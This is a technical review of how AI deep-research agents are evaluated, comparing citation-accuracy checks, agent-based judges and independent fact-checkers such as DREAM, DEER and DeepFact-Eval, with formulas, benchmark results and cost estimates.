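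The audit's results differ sharply from the original FACT results, in which Perplexity's agent had an accuracy of 90.2% and Google's 81.4%. The questions, dates and judge models were all different, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. Changing the tasks and the tested versions may be enough to move the numbers, so a citation accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. The Decoder reports that when a team from the phone maker Oppo applied FACT to 100 new tasks, OpenAI's agent came first with 65.98%, compared with 78.0% in the original tests.

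### Where the citation went wrong

A bad citation in a finished report may come from any of the models that worked on it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes through Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

The researchers ran each system on 20 tasks from that benchmark and measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the ones they have. A missing citation therefore counts as a failure. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

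For each sentence that failed, a judge model compared the sentence with the material that the orchestrator had received when it wrote the report. The test has four possible errors, in this order:

1. If the material does not fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
2. If the support depends on passages that had no citation, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If the passages had citations but the sentence has none, the error is an uncited output.
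4. If the sentence has some citations but lacks ones it needs, the error is insufficient citations.

Suppose a researcher model's note says that Norvale has 210 electric buses and cites the fleet list. If the orchestrator writes 250, that is a hallucination, and if it writes 210 without the link, that is an uncited output. If the sentence passes all four tests, the mistake must have happened earlier. The judge then examines the model that wrote the note, and works backwards until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

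The method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, as well as 52.6% of those in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's. But it works backward from the report and stops at the first error it finds, so these shares may be too high. For example, if a researcher model invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped the citation for it, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

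When Hirsch and colleagues sampled the models' outputs separately, they found mistakes in 70.8% of sentences from AI-Q's researcher model and 30.9% of those from its orchestrator. Many of the researcher model's sentences may never have reached a final report. Extracts from a single document had mistakes in 3.8% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for summaries that combined all the documents from a search.

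The kinds of error matter as much as the number of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with about 11% in MS-Agent's. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes instead of the sources, which a programmer could probably fix. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and typically the orchestrator had invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's RACE scores were still competitive with MS-Agent's.

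Hirsch and colleagues avoided dead and altered pages by using the copies of pages in each system's log instead of fetching them again. Outside evaluators need the logs to do this, and the websites of commercial products generally don't provide them. To test the judge, people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the judge chose the same label for 76% of them.

The researchers then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first replaced its researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages, and the second added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and to 69.6% with the second. The standard errors were between three and four points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

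RACE scores stayed between 52.4 and 52.6, as expected from a method that removes citations before scoring. A developer who relied on RACE would have seen no reason to make either change.

### When the source is wrong or old

All these methods can approve a false claim if the cited page contains the same error. The magazine article that counted Norvale's buses on order supports the number 120, and so does the agency's outdated fleet list. When Ben Avraham and colleagues tested FACT on false claims with matching sources, its accuracy score stayed close to 100%.

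DREAM tries to account for the quality of sources with a score for domain authoritativeness. It reduces each cited address to its domain, such as nature.com, and counts each domain once per report. A judge model then rates the domain from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading academic institutions get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The score for a report is

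DA = (1 / |D|) Σ_d S_d / 10

where D is the set of cited domains and S_d is the rating of domain d.

A rating for a whole website cannot show whether a particular page is right. The agency's fleet list from January 2025 would probably get a 9, while a blog with the current number might get a 3. Counting each domain once also ignores how much a report depends on it, so a report that cites a government site once and a blog thirty times gets the simple average of the two ratings.

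The formula is undefined for a report that cites nothing, because |D| is zero. The published results nevertheless give Tongyi's agent 0.00 on the two benchmarks where it produced no citations. Even the worst possible source would score 0.1, or 10 on the published scale, so these zeros reflect missing sources, not bad ones. If empty reports counted as zeros, an agent that cited excellent sources in one report out of ten, and none in the others, would score about 9.

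This probably explains why Smolagents' score on DeepResearch Bench varied so much with the choice of judge. The score was 9.44 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.30 with Kimi K2.5 and 60.72 with DeepSeek V3.2. The same three judges gave LangChain's agent, which cites often, between 84.63 and 86.32. The judges seem to agree about the quality of websites but not about whether a report contains citations. Ben Avraham and colleagues call the differences between judges minor and emphasise that the agents' ranking on this measure did not change.

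Evaluators can also treat a citation as a reason to check a claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge model not to treat web addresses in a report as proof of factual support. For each criterion, the judge can request one outside check of a specific passage if the result could change the score.

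## How an evaluator with search tools is built

The judge in *CompareDR* can request one outside check for each criterion. Ben Avraham and colleagues go further. Under their principle of capability parity, an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it assesses, including the ability to find sources, check claims against them and reason about the evidence. If an agent has to search the web to learn how many electric buses Norvale runs, its evaluator should be able to search for the number too.

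Before DREAM, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, described an agent judge as having "similar abilities as the agents it evaluates". The first such judges assessed software.

### Earlier judges for code and web search

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave three AI programming systems 55 tasks with a total of 365 requirements, such as saving a chart in a particular folder. A plain judge model and an agent then checked which requirements each system had met. The agent could map a project's files, find the relevant one and open it.

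For a system called OpenHands, the agent's verdicts matched the consensus of three human experts on 90% of the requirements, compared with 60% for the plain judge. The gap was much smaller for MetaGPT, at 89% against 84%, because MetaGPT met few requirements and a judge that nearly always answered "no" was usually right. The experts needed 86.5 hours to evaluate all three systems. The agent took about two hours and cost $31, while the plain judge took 11 minutes and cost $30.

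*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to web search. The benchmark has 130 tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture that fit a budget. Each task has its own judge, a Python script with a tree of yes-or-no checks. A model extracts details such as a product's name, price and link from the answer and compares them with a screenshot of the cited page. If an essential check fails, the branch above it scores zero. Otherwise, the branch gets the average score of its non-essential checks. The trees have 50 nodes on average, and the largest has 603.

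This judge receives only the finished answer and its citations, although Ben Avraham and colleagues describe it as tracing an agent's path through websites. It opens the cited pages but doesn't look for others, so it could accept a false claim from a bad source, much as FACT does. People had to check and correct every script. Building the tasks and their judges took at least 1,000 hours.

### Writing the criteria before reading a report

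In DREAM, an agent writes the criteria, starting with only the research query. The agent can search the web, the research archive arXiv and the code-sharing site GitHub. It first chooses the tools that suit the query, to avoid irrelevant results, and then does its own research.

The agent writes two kinds of criteria, a fact checklist and a set of reasoning probes. The checklist consists of yes-or-no questions about essential facts, such as "Does the report state that Norvale runs 210 electric buses?" The probes are open questions about the report's argument. One probe might be whether the argument for converting the northern depot next is sound, given the capacity of the local grid. Each probe has a plan that lists what to extract from the report, what outside evidence to look for and how to compare the two.

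The agent writes the criteria before it sees any report, so evaluators can apply them to every report on the same query, and no report's choice of topics can influence them. However, the agent can't anticipate every error a report might make. If a report invents a fire at one of Norvale's depots, the criteria are unlikely to cover it. DREAM handles such claims with a separate step that takes them from the report and checks whether they are true.

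If the agent finds the outdated fleet list and writes 120 into the checklist, every report with the correct number loses a point. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn that when an evaluator works in stages, a flawed rubric constrains all later judgments.

### Sending each metric to an evaluator

The second phase begins when there is a report to score. DREAM has six metrics, and it sends each one to the simplest evaluator that can apply it:

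| Metric | Source of the criteria | What applies them | Outside information used at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Fixed rubric | Judge model | None |
| Fact checklist | Agent with search tools | Judge model | None beyond the facts in the checklist |
| Reasoning quality | Agent with search tools | Agent with search tools | Whatever the agent looks up |
| Factual correctness | Fixed procedure | Pipeline | Search results |
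| Citation integrity | Fixed procedure | Pipeline | The cited pages |
| Domain authoritativeness | Fixed procedure | Pipeline | None beyond the model's knowledge of websites |

In a pipeline, the designers fix the steps in advance. Models carry out many of them, such as writing search queries or comparing a claim with a page, but they can't add a step when the evidence looks odd. An agent can add steps, so if it finds two different figures for the capacity of Norvale's grid, it can search for a third source before it gives a verdict.

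In DREAM, an agent applies only one of the six metrics and writes the criteria for two, although Ben Avraham and colleagues describe it as "making evaluation itself agentic". The metrics for writing quality, citation integrity and domain authoritativeness use no agent or web search, either to set criteria or to score the report.

Whether the pipelines count as agentic depends partly on the definition. The definition used by You et al. includes fixed procedures, as long as the evaluator gathers evidence or makes a targeted check and uses the result in its verdict. DREAM's pipelines for facts and citations meet that definition. FACT arguably does too, although Ben Avraham et al. group it with the evaluators that lack the abilities they need. The label "agentic" is therefore a poor guide to what an evaluator can catch. It is more useful to know whether the evaluator looks for evidence that the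 report's author did not choose.

Keeping agents out of most of the scoring makes it more consistent, because a pipeline follows the same steps for every report, while an agent may investigate one report more thoroughly than another. Agents also cost more and take longer. Ben Avraham and colleagues list this as a limitation of DREAM but give no figures. However, the routing rule is a weaker requirement than parity, since each evaluator needs only the abilities that its own metric requires.

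### How people rated the criteria

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether an agent writes good criteria by comparing three ways of producing them for tasks from DeepResearch Bench. A plain model wrote the criteria in one step, from memory. An agent wrote them in several steps but had no access to outside sources. The full agent also worked in several steps and could search.

Experts and non-experts rated each criterion from 1 to 3 for relevance, clarity and verifiability, meaning whether someone could confirm the answer objectively. For reasoning probes, they also rated whether the plan was sound. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

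| Criteria | Method | Relevance | Verifiability | Clarity | Soundness of plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items | Plain model | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 | – | 0.79 |
| | Agent without retrieval | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 | – | 0.83 |
| | Agent with retrieval | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | 0.92 |
| Reasoning probes | Plain model | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Agent without retrieval | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
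| | Agent with retrieval | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Search helped most with the verifiability of checklist items, which rose from 0.75 to 0.91. That makes sense, because a model has to find the number of buses before it can write a question that contains it. Working in several steps improved the soundness of plans more than search did. It raised the rating from 0.70 to 0.92, and search added another 0.07.

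The researchers measured agreement between raters with Kendall's W, which is 0 when their rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If m raters each rank n methods,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each method's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If six raters all put the three methods in the same order, the totals are 6, 12 and 18, so S is 72 and W is 1.

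The mean W in the study was 0.69. It was 0.58 for relevance and for clarity, 0.78 for verifiability and 0.86 for the soundness of plans. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't give the number of raters, but the published p-values fit six raters under the usual chi-squared test. They attribute much of the disagreement to the two methods without search, which often produced similar criteria. W measures only agreement on the order of the methods, so two raters could both prefer the full agent overall and still disagree about many individual criteria.

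The study supports using search when a model writes criteria. But it included no criteria written by people, so it can't show that the agent's criteria are as good as the human-written ones in ResearchRubrics. Rating criteria one at a time is also a weak test of whether the list leaves out something important.

More importantly, people rated the criteria, not the verdicts. "Does the report state that Norvale runs 210 electric buses?" is a clear and verifiable question, but a judge can still misread the report and answer it wrongly. The risk is greater for reasoning probes, because the agent has to find evidence, interpret it and decide how many points to deduct. DREAM's other experiments test whether scores fall when reports get worse, and none compares individual verdicts with people's.

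Gou and colleagues tested both the rubrics and the judges for Mind2Web 2. A human evaluator accepted all 15 rubrics in a sample, with small suggestions for two, then repeated 720 of the judges' checks and disagreed with the judges on 35. After a review, the researchers attributed 27 of the disagreements to mistakes by the human evaluator, seven to mistakes by the judges, and one to sources that gave different years. This gave the judges an accuracy of 99%. The true figure may be lower, since one of the judges' developers reviewed the disagreements and nobody reviewed the checks on which both sides agreed. Still, DREAM's human study lacks this kind of evidence.

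### Does an evaluator need all of the agent's abilities?

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, as with a Sudoku. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the difference on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose short answers are hard to find. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a possible answer but only 18 to evaluate one.

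The advantage is smaller for research reports than for BrowseComp, which deliberately uses questions whose answers are easy to check. The number of buses in Norvale is also easy to check. The claim that Norvale should convert its northern depot next is much harder to verify, because an evaluator has to consider the alternatives, as the agent did.

Giving a checker the whole problem can be counterproductive. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested a checker, DeepVerifier, on answers from a web research agent. One version could consult outside sources but did not split its task into smaller questions. It tended to solve the whole problem again and was prone to the same reasoning errors as the agent. Another version did not check answers against sources. Every answer it flagged was wrong, but it missed many other errors. The full system, which looked up answers to narrow questions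 about likely weak points, was the most accurate.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes the research system Apodex, similarly argues that a checker as capable as the main agent can introduce a new chain of errors if it tries to solve the whole problem again. Apodex's checkers therefore get smaller tasks, such as looking for a counterexample or confirming a date, though they may run on a model as large as the agent's.

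Zhuge and colleagues also found that giving their judge more abilities did not always help. They added its eight modules one at a time. With four, which let it map, read and locate files and decide whether a requirement was met, the judge agreed with the experts on 330 of the 365 requirements for OpenHands. With all eight, including a planner and a memory of earlier verdicts, it agreed on 321. The researchers suspect that the planner was unstable and that mistakes in the memory led to further mistakes. The difference is small and comes from one system, and the projects were too short for the code-search module to help much.

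There is also evidence that simple checks are not enough for expert-level reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a checker that reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, asks detailed questions about each one and searches again if the evidence is thin. Its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of SAFE, an older system that matches claims against snippets of search results, and 14.3 points higher than that of GPTResearcher, a deep research agent adapted for checking claims. The gap with SAFE suggests that a checker needs considerable research ability, and the gap with GPTResearcher suggests that its method of checking matters too.

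Another argument for parity is that a limited evaluator may not see everything the agent produced. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied judges for investment-banking tasks in which agents produce spreadsheets and slides. A judge that receives only the text of a spreadsheet can't tell whether a total comes from a formula or was typed in. The researchers recommend giving the judge the same files and tools as the agent, but not permission to change the agent's work.

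Their judge, Gandalf, follows this advice and chooses its own steps for each criterion. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, it found unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.864, compared with 0.852 for the strongest of three existing judges, and it cost a fifth as much. With GPT-5.4 models, it led by more than 0.12. The case for identical tools is weaker for research reports because they are mostly text, but it could apply to a report that includes a spreadsheet of costs.

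Dücker and colleagues also offer a way to identify the abilities a judge needs without assuming that it must match the agent. They started from an earlier set of banking rubrics, described what a judge would have to do to check each criterion, and grouped the descriptions into nine abilities. They then labelled each of the 2,464 criteria in the final set with the abilities it required. Recalculating a figure was the main requirement for 21% of these criteria, and comparing a number with its source was the main requirement for 16%. For the Norvale report, the same exercise would probably show that a judge needs only careful reading for the fact checklist, but search tools and some arithmetic for the recommendation about the depot.

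Parity is easiest to defend for the work DREAM does before it sees a report. An evaluator can't know that a report has missed a limit on Norvale's grid unless it finds the limit itself, which can take as much research as writing the report. Once the limit is on the checklist, a judge without search tools can check whether the report mentions it.

Giving an evaluator the same abilities as the agent also does not make it independent. If the two run on the same model and use the same search engine, both may find the magazine article that counts buses on order and accept its figure of 120.

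## Checking claims against independent evidence

To catch a false claim that matches its citation, a checker has to look at sources the report's author did not choose, such as the Norvale bus agency's own records. Several evaluators now search the web for such evidence, but they differ in how they treat claims the search can't settle and how closely they read what they find. Either choice can change a report's score by 20 points or more.

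### How DREAM checks facts

DREAM's metric for factual correctness ignores citations. A model first picks the 30 factual claims that matter most to the research question. It receives the current date, so it can work out what a phrase like "the current fleet" refers to. Because the number of claims is fixed, DREAM checks a smaller share of a long report than of a short one. In the tests by Ben Avraham and colleagues, Smolagents' reports were roughly 2 to 2.5 times as long as Tongyi's.

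Next, a model writes several search queries for each claim. DREAM uses neutral queries, such as "number of electric buses in Norvale", because they are more likely to find other figures. A search for "Norvale 120 electric buses" would favour pages that contain the number 120, including the magazine article that counted buses on order. The system then combines the results and removes duplicates.

A model then goes through the pages twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it. Finally, a judge model compares the two collections and chooses one of four labels:

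- Supported: the evidence explicitly confirms the claim.
- Partially supported: the evidence is mixed, or it confirms the claim but differs on details.
- Contradicted: the evidence clearly refutes the claim.
- Unverifiable: the evidence is too thin or indirect to decide.

The score for a report is

F = (N_supp + 0.5 N_part) / (N_supp + N_part + N_con)

where each N is the number of claims with that label. An agent's score is the average over its reports.

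Suppose the judge finds that 12 of the 30 claims in the Norvale report are supported, 6 are partially supported, 2 are contradicted and 10 are unverifiable. Partially supported claims count as half and unverifiable claims are left out, so the score is (12 + 3) / (12 + 6 + 2), or 0.75. Including the unverifiable claims in the denominator would lower the score to 15 / 30, or 0.50.

If unverifiable claims are left out of the score, invented claims often go unpenalized. When a report makes up a fire at one of Norvale's depots, there is unlikely to be a web page saying that no fire took place, so the claim is unverifiable and doesn't lower the score. A report with one supported claim and 29 unverifiable ones would get a perfect score. The argument for leaving them out is that true claims can be unverifiable too, because the evidence is behind a paywall or the search engine missed it, and the report's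 author is not to blame for that.

Because a partially supported claim gets half a point, a report with twenty of them scores 0.50, the same as a report with ten supported claims and ten contradicted ones. The second report is probably worse for the official in Norvale, who would act on ten false claims.

Across the three benchmarks, Smolagents' agent had the highest factual score, Tongyi's came second with 55.09, and LangChain's had the lowest. On DeepResearch Bench alone, Tongyi's agent came first with 58.58, although it cited nothing there. The order there stayed the same with two other judge models. Ben Avraham and colleagues report that LangChain's agent had more unverifiable or contradicted claims, so it might have fallen further behind if unverifiable claims counted.

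### Nine commercial systems, with and without the unknowns

Other evaluators keep unsettled claims in the denominator. In *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, the factuality score is the share of extracted claims that a web search confirms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *DeepResearchEval* and publish enough detail to show how much it affects the scores. They collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems, nearly all in August and September 2025, and checked all 900.

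Their checker is an agent running on GPT-5-mini. It splits a report into parts and looks for statements with numbers, dates, events, places or people, cited or not. It then searches the web, in up to 30 turns, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. A partly wrong statement counts as wrong, whereas DREAM would probably give it half a point.

This table shows the average results per report. The last column leaves out unknown statements, as DREAM's formula would.

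| System | Statements | Wrong | Unknown | Right, as a share of all | Right, leaving out unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% | 88.3% |
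| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Leaving out the unknowns would raise Perplexity's score by 21 points and Manus's by 13. The ranking would barely change, with OpenAI overtaking DeepSeek and Claude overtaking Grok. So the choice of denominator matters more for judging how far to trust a report than for comparing systems.

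Every system had roughly two to four times as many unknown statements as wrong ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main risk comes from weakly grounded claims, not outright errors. That may be right, but a checker can also label a statement unknown because it searched badly.

The checker found 87 statements to check in the average Gemini report. DREAM's limit of 30 would cover about a third of them.

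Wang and colleagues also had a plain judge model score the reports for quality, using criteria that deliberately left out factual accuracy. Manus ranked first for facts but eighth for quality, while Claude ranked eighth for facts but second for quality. Across the nine systems, the rank correlation between the two scores was about −0.08, so quality scores were almost unrelated to how many statements the checker could confirm.

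To test the checker, four experts labelled 80 statements. Their verdicts matched the checker's 73% of the time when "wrong" and "unknown" counted as the same answer. An expert using GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. In one case, a report said that training the model DeepSeek V3 took 2,788 million hours of processor time. The true figure is 2.788 million, and the human annotator missed the error.

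The checker's accuracy would be about 90% if it was right wherever it agreed with the experts, but nobody reviewed the cases where they agreed. The reviewer also had help from a model in the same family as the checker's.

In both published examples of the checker's mistakes, it was too strict. In one, a report gave the cost of basic AI systems for triaging patients as $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found other price ranges that overlapped with this one and labelled the statement "unknown". Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake because the original source gives the same range as the report. But matching the source doesn't show that the range is accurate, so "unknown" seems defensible.

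### DREAM's corruption test

Ben Avraham and colleagues used 15 pairs of claims to test whether DREAM's factual score depends on whether claims are true. Each pair has a true claim and a false one on the same topic, and each claim comes with a web page that supports it. One false claim is that people use only 10% of their brains. Another, based on a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true claim in that pair is that less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume is illicit.

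The researchers assembled sets of 15 claims and gradually replaced true claims with false ones. A perfect checker would score a set of nine true claims and six false ones at 60%. As the share of false claims rose, FACT's score stayed close to 100%, while DREAM's fell almost in a straight line. Unverifiable claims don't affect DREAM's score, so this steady decline suggests that the judge labelled most of the false claims as contradicted rather than unverifiable.

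FACT's result follows from the test's design. The researchers chose pages that supported the false claims, so any citation check that worked properly had to approve them. The experiment clearly shows that citation checks can miss false claims, but it can't show how often real reports contain false claims that their sources support.

The researchers also skipped the first step of DREAM's pipeline and gave the claims directly to the checker. In normal use, a model first has to find the false claim in a report of several thousand words and rank it among the 30 most important. If it ranks Norvale's bus count 31st, DREAM won't check the number.

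A bigger problem is that many of the false claims are famous myths, such as a flat Earth, staged moon landings and humans living alongside dinosaurs. A current model could probably reject these from memory, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) is about this kind of fact checking. Ben Avraham and colleagues did not run a judge without search tools on the same claims, so it is unclear how much of DREAM's success came from searching.

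That comparison would have been worth making, because search doesn't always help. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark of claims about American court decisions, a model got 60.0% of its verdicts right without search and 57.4% with open web search. The paper recommends restricting searches to a validated set of cases. Web search may well be more useful for checking claims about Norvale's buses than about legal precedents, but this needs to be tested.

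Some of the "false" claims are not clearly false. One is that climate forecasts have fundamental uncertainties about natural variability and that warming may be less catastrophic than models predict. Another is that widespread use of electric vehicles "may" increase emissions because of battery materials. A careful checker could call both partially supported. In a set of 15 claims, changing one verdict from contradicted to supported moves the score by almost seven points.

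### DeepFact-Eval and the two ways to be wrong

Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval, the checker they published in March 2026, under more realistic conditions. They used it to assess 621 sentences from 15 research reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. They had planted subtle errors in some of the sentences, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification.

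The checker works as follows:

1. It reads the whole report to understand the sentence. "The fleet has doubled since then" means nothing without the earlier date.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different angles.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, keeping up to 40, and a cheaper model summarises them.
4. It asks detailed questions about each document, to recover facts that the summary left out. For Norvale, it might ask whether a figure of 120 includes buses on order.
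5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can search once more before giving a verdict and its reasons.

The verdicts are "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory", and a sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is. To compare checkers, Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported". In the table, precision is the share of a checker's "supported" verdicts that were correct, and recall is the share of supported sentences that the checker labelled "supported". The checkers ran on GPT-4.1 in every row except the last.

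| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

FIRE was the most accurate of the four checkers that, like SAFE, rely on snippets from search results. GPT-Researcher was the most accurate of the research agents not built for the task.

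The published numbers imply that about 60% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that always answered "supported" would have been right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than FIRE.

SAFE and GPT-Researcher make opposite mistakes. Evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a long document, and a snippet seldom contains all of it. When a checker like SAFE finds no matching passage, it tends to call the claim unsupported, which is why SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences. GPT-Researcher reads more but accepts documents as evidence when they are merely about the right topic. If it found a study of Norvale's grid, it might approve any plausible sentence about the northern depot's power supply. Judging by its precision and recall, it approved roughly three-quarters of the unsupported sentences.

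DeepFact-Eval approved about a fifth of the unsupported sentences, about the same as SAFE, but rejected only 12% of the supported ones. The detailed questions in step 4 probably explain the difference, since they make the checker look for the particular fact and not just the topic.

Errors like these carry over into a report's score. If the checkers made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, then in a report with 100 checkable claims, 80 of them supported, SAFE would approve about 36 claims, GPT-Researcher about 94 and DeepFact-Eval about 75. DeepFact-Eval comes closest to the true figure of 80, partly because the unsupported claims it approves offset some of the supported claims it rejects.

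The test may have favoured DeepFact-Eval for two reasons. First, the snippet-based checkers work on small, separate facts, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if a checker rejected any one of its facts. If a sentence contains four true facts and the checker has an independent 80% chance of approving each, it will approve the whole sentence only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Second, the experts who settled the correct answers had read verdicts from DeepFact-Eval before making their final decisions.

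A larger search budget raised GPT-Researcher's cost per claim from $0.18 to $0.28, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval reached 72.5% even on Qwen3-32B, a small open model, which was higher than GPT-Researcher's accuracy on GPT-4.1. The checking procedure appears to matter at least as much as the model or the amount of searching.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by making the search easy. In one condition, the document collections were so small that a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. More elaborate search strategies used many more model calls without improving accuracy. The remaining mistakes came from the judge, which could give the wrong verdict even when its input included the right sentence.

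### What it costs to check a whole report

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices. Checking a report with 300 claims would cost $348. To save money, the checker can assess related claims together, using the same searches and documents. Assessing claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $63 for the report, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

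| Claims checked together | Cost of 300 claims | Accuracy | Expected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $348 | 83.4% | 50 |
| 5 | $90 | 77.9% | 66 |
| 10 | $63 | 76.3% | 71 |

Checking claims in groups of five instead of one at a time saves $258 per report, and increasing the group size to ten saves only another $27.

Checking claims across a whole benchmark is expensive. For 900 reports, the number in *DeepResearchEval*, checking 300 claims per report would cost about $313,000 one claim at a time and about $57,000 in groups of ten. DREAM's limit of 30 claims looks more reasonable given these costs, since checking 30 claims would cost only about $35 even at DeepFact-Eval's most expensive setting.

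An evaluator could also check some claims more thoroughly than others. Huang and colleagues used a method like this to choose sentences for their human experts, favouring those that were central to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker had already flagged as doubtful. The same method could send Norvale's bus count to the full checker and the name of the agency's director to a less thorough one. It would miss errors in minor claims that the automatic checker had not flagged, but those errors do the least damage.

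### Checking every claim against the report's own sources

Han and colleagues, who built the benchmark DEER, check cited and uncited claims across the whole report at a much lower cost, about $0.50 to $1.00 per report including the quality scores. Their method is cheaper because the evaluator uses the pages the report already cites instead of searching for new evidence.

The difficulty is to decide which page an uncited claim should be compared with. A model looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on and borrows their citations. For a sentence s, the full set of citations is

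V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃_{k ∈ R(s)} C(s_k)

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences on which s depends.

The slides for *DEER* give an example about solar cells. One sentence, with a citation, says that a type of cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next attributes the improvement to layering different materials. It has no citation but clearly refers to the first sentence, so the evaluator checks it against the same source. A third says that the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. Nothing earlier in the text supports this, so the evaluator records it as a claim without a source.

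This procedure finds unsupported claims that FACT would ignore, but it can't correct for a bad source. Suppose the Norvale report cites the magazine for its figure of 120 buses and then adds, without a citation, that the city has passed its target of 100. The procedure checks both claims against the magazine article and passes them, but both are false because the agency has only ever run 80 buses.

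Han and colleagues also tested claim extraction, which DREAM's corruption test did not cover. With GPT-5-mini reading ten paragraphs at a time, the system found 92% of the claims that people had identified. It was less reliable at sorting them into types, with an F1 score of 69 out of 100, and a claim's type determines whether the evaluator checks it.

In DEER, checking claims in groups of 20 raised the F1 score from 87 to 92, the opposite of the effect in DeepFact-Eval. It also cut the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $12.84 to $3.46. The effects on F1 may differ because DEER's evaluator already has the relevant pages, so the claims in a group don't have to share a limited number of searches.

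DEER's "claim factuality" measure relies on the report's own sources. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "factuality" in a similar sense in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. They found that the cited pages supported 63.6% of the cited claims in reports by OpenAI's agent on questions from ResearchRubrics. These supported claims made up 28.8% of all claims, cited or not. Neither percentage measures how many claims were true, so anyone comparing "factuality" scores has to find out where the evidence came from.

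*CompareDR* avoids the confusion by asking its judge for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge may use only the cited source for the first verdict, but any evidence the evaluator has collected for the second. The magazine's bus count could then be "supported" as a citation and "contradicted" as a fact. *CompareDR* also tells the judge that failing to obtain a page is not evidence against a claim.

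### When sources disagree

Some claims have no settled answer. For example, two competent studies might disagree about whether Norvale's electric buses cost less to run than its diesel ones. DREAM collects supporting and opposing passages separately, so its judge would receive both. But the best-fitting label is "partially supported", which also covers claims with a wrong detail. A report that presents one side of an open debate as fact would therefore get the same half point as a report that gives a slightly wrong date.

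DeepFact-Eval's verdicts depend on how credible the sources are. A claim is supported only if no equally credible source contradicts it, and it is contradictory if a reliable source refutes it and nothing equally strong supports it. If the evidence conflicts and neither side is clearly stronger, the claim is inconclusive. These rules are sensible, but the judge model still has to assess credibility, for example whether a bus manufacturer's study is as credible as a university's.

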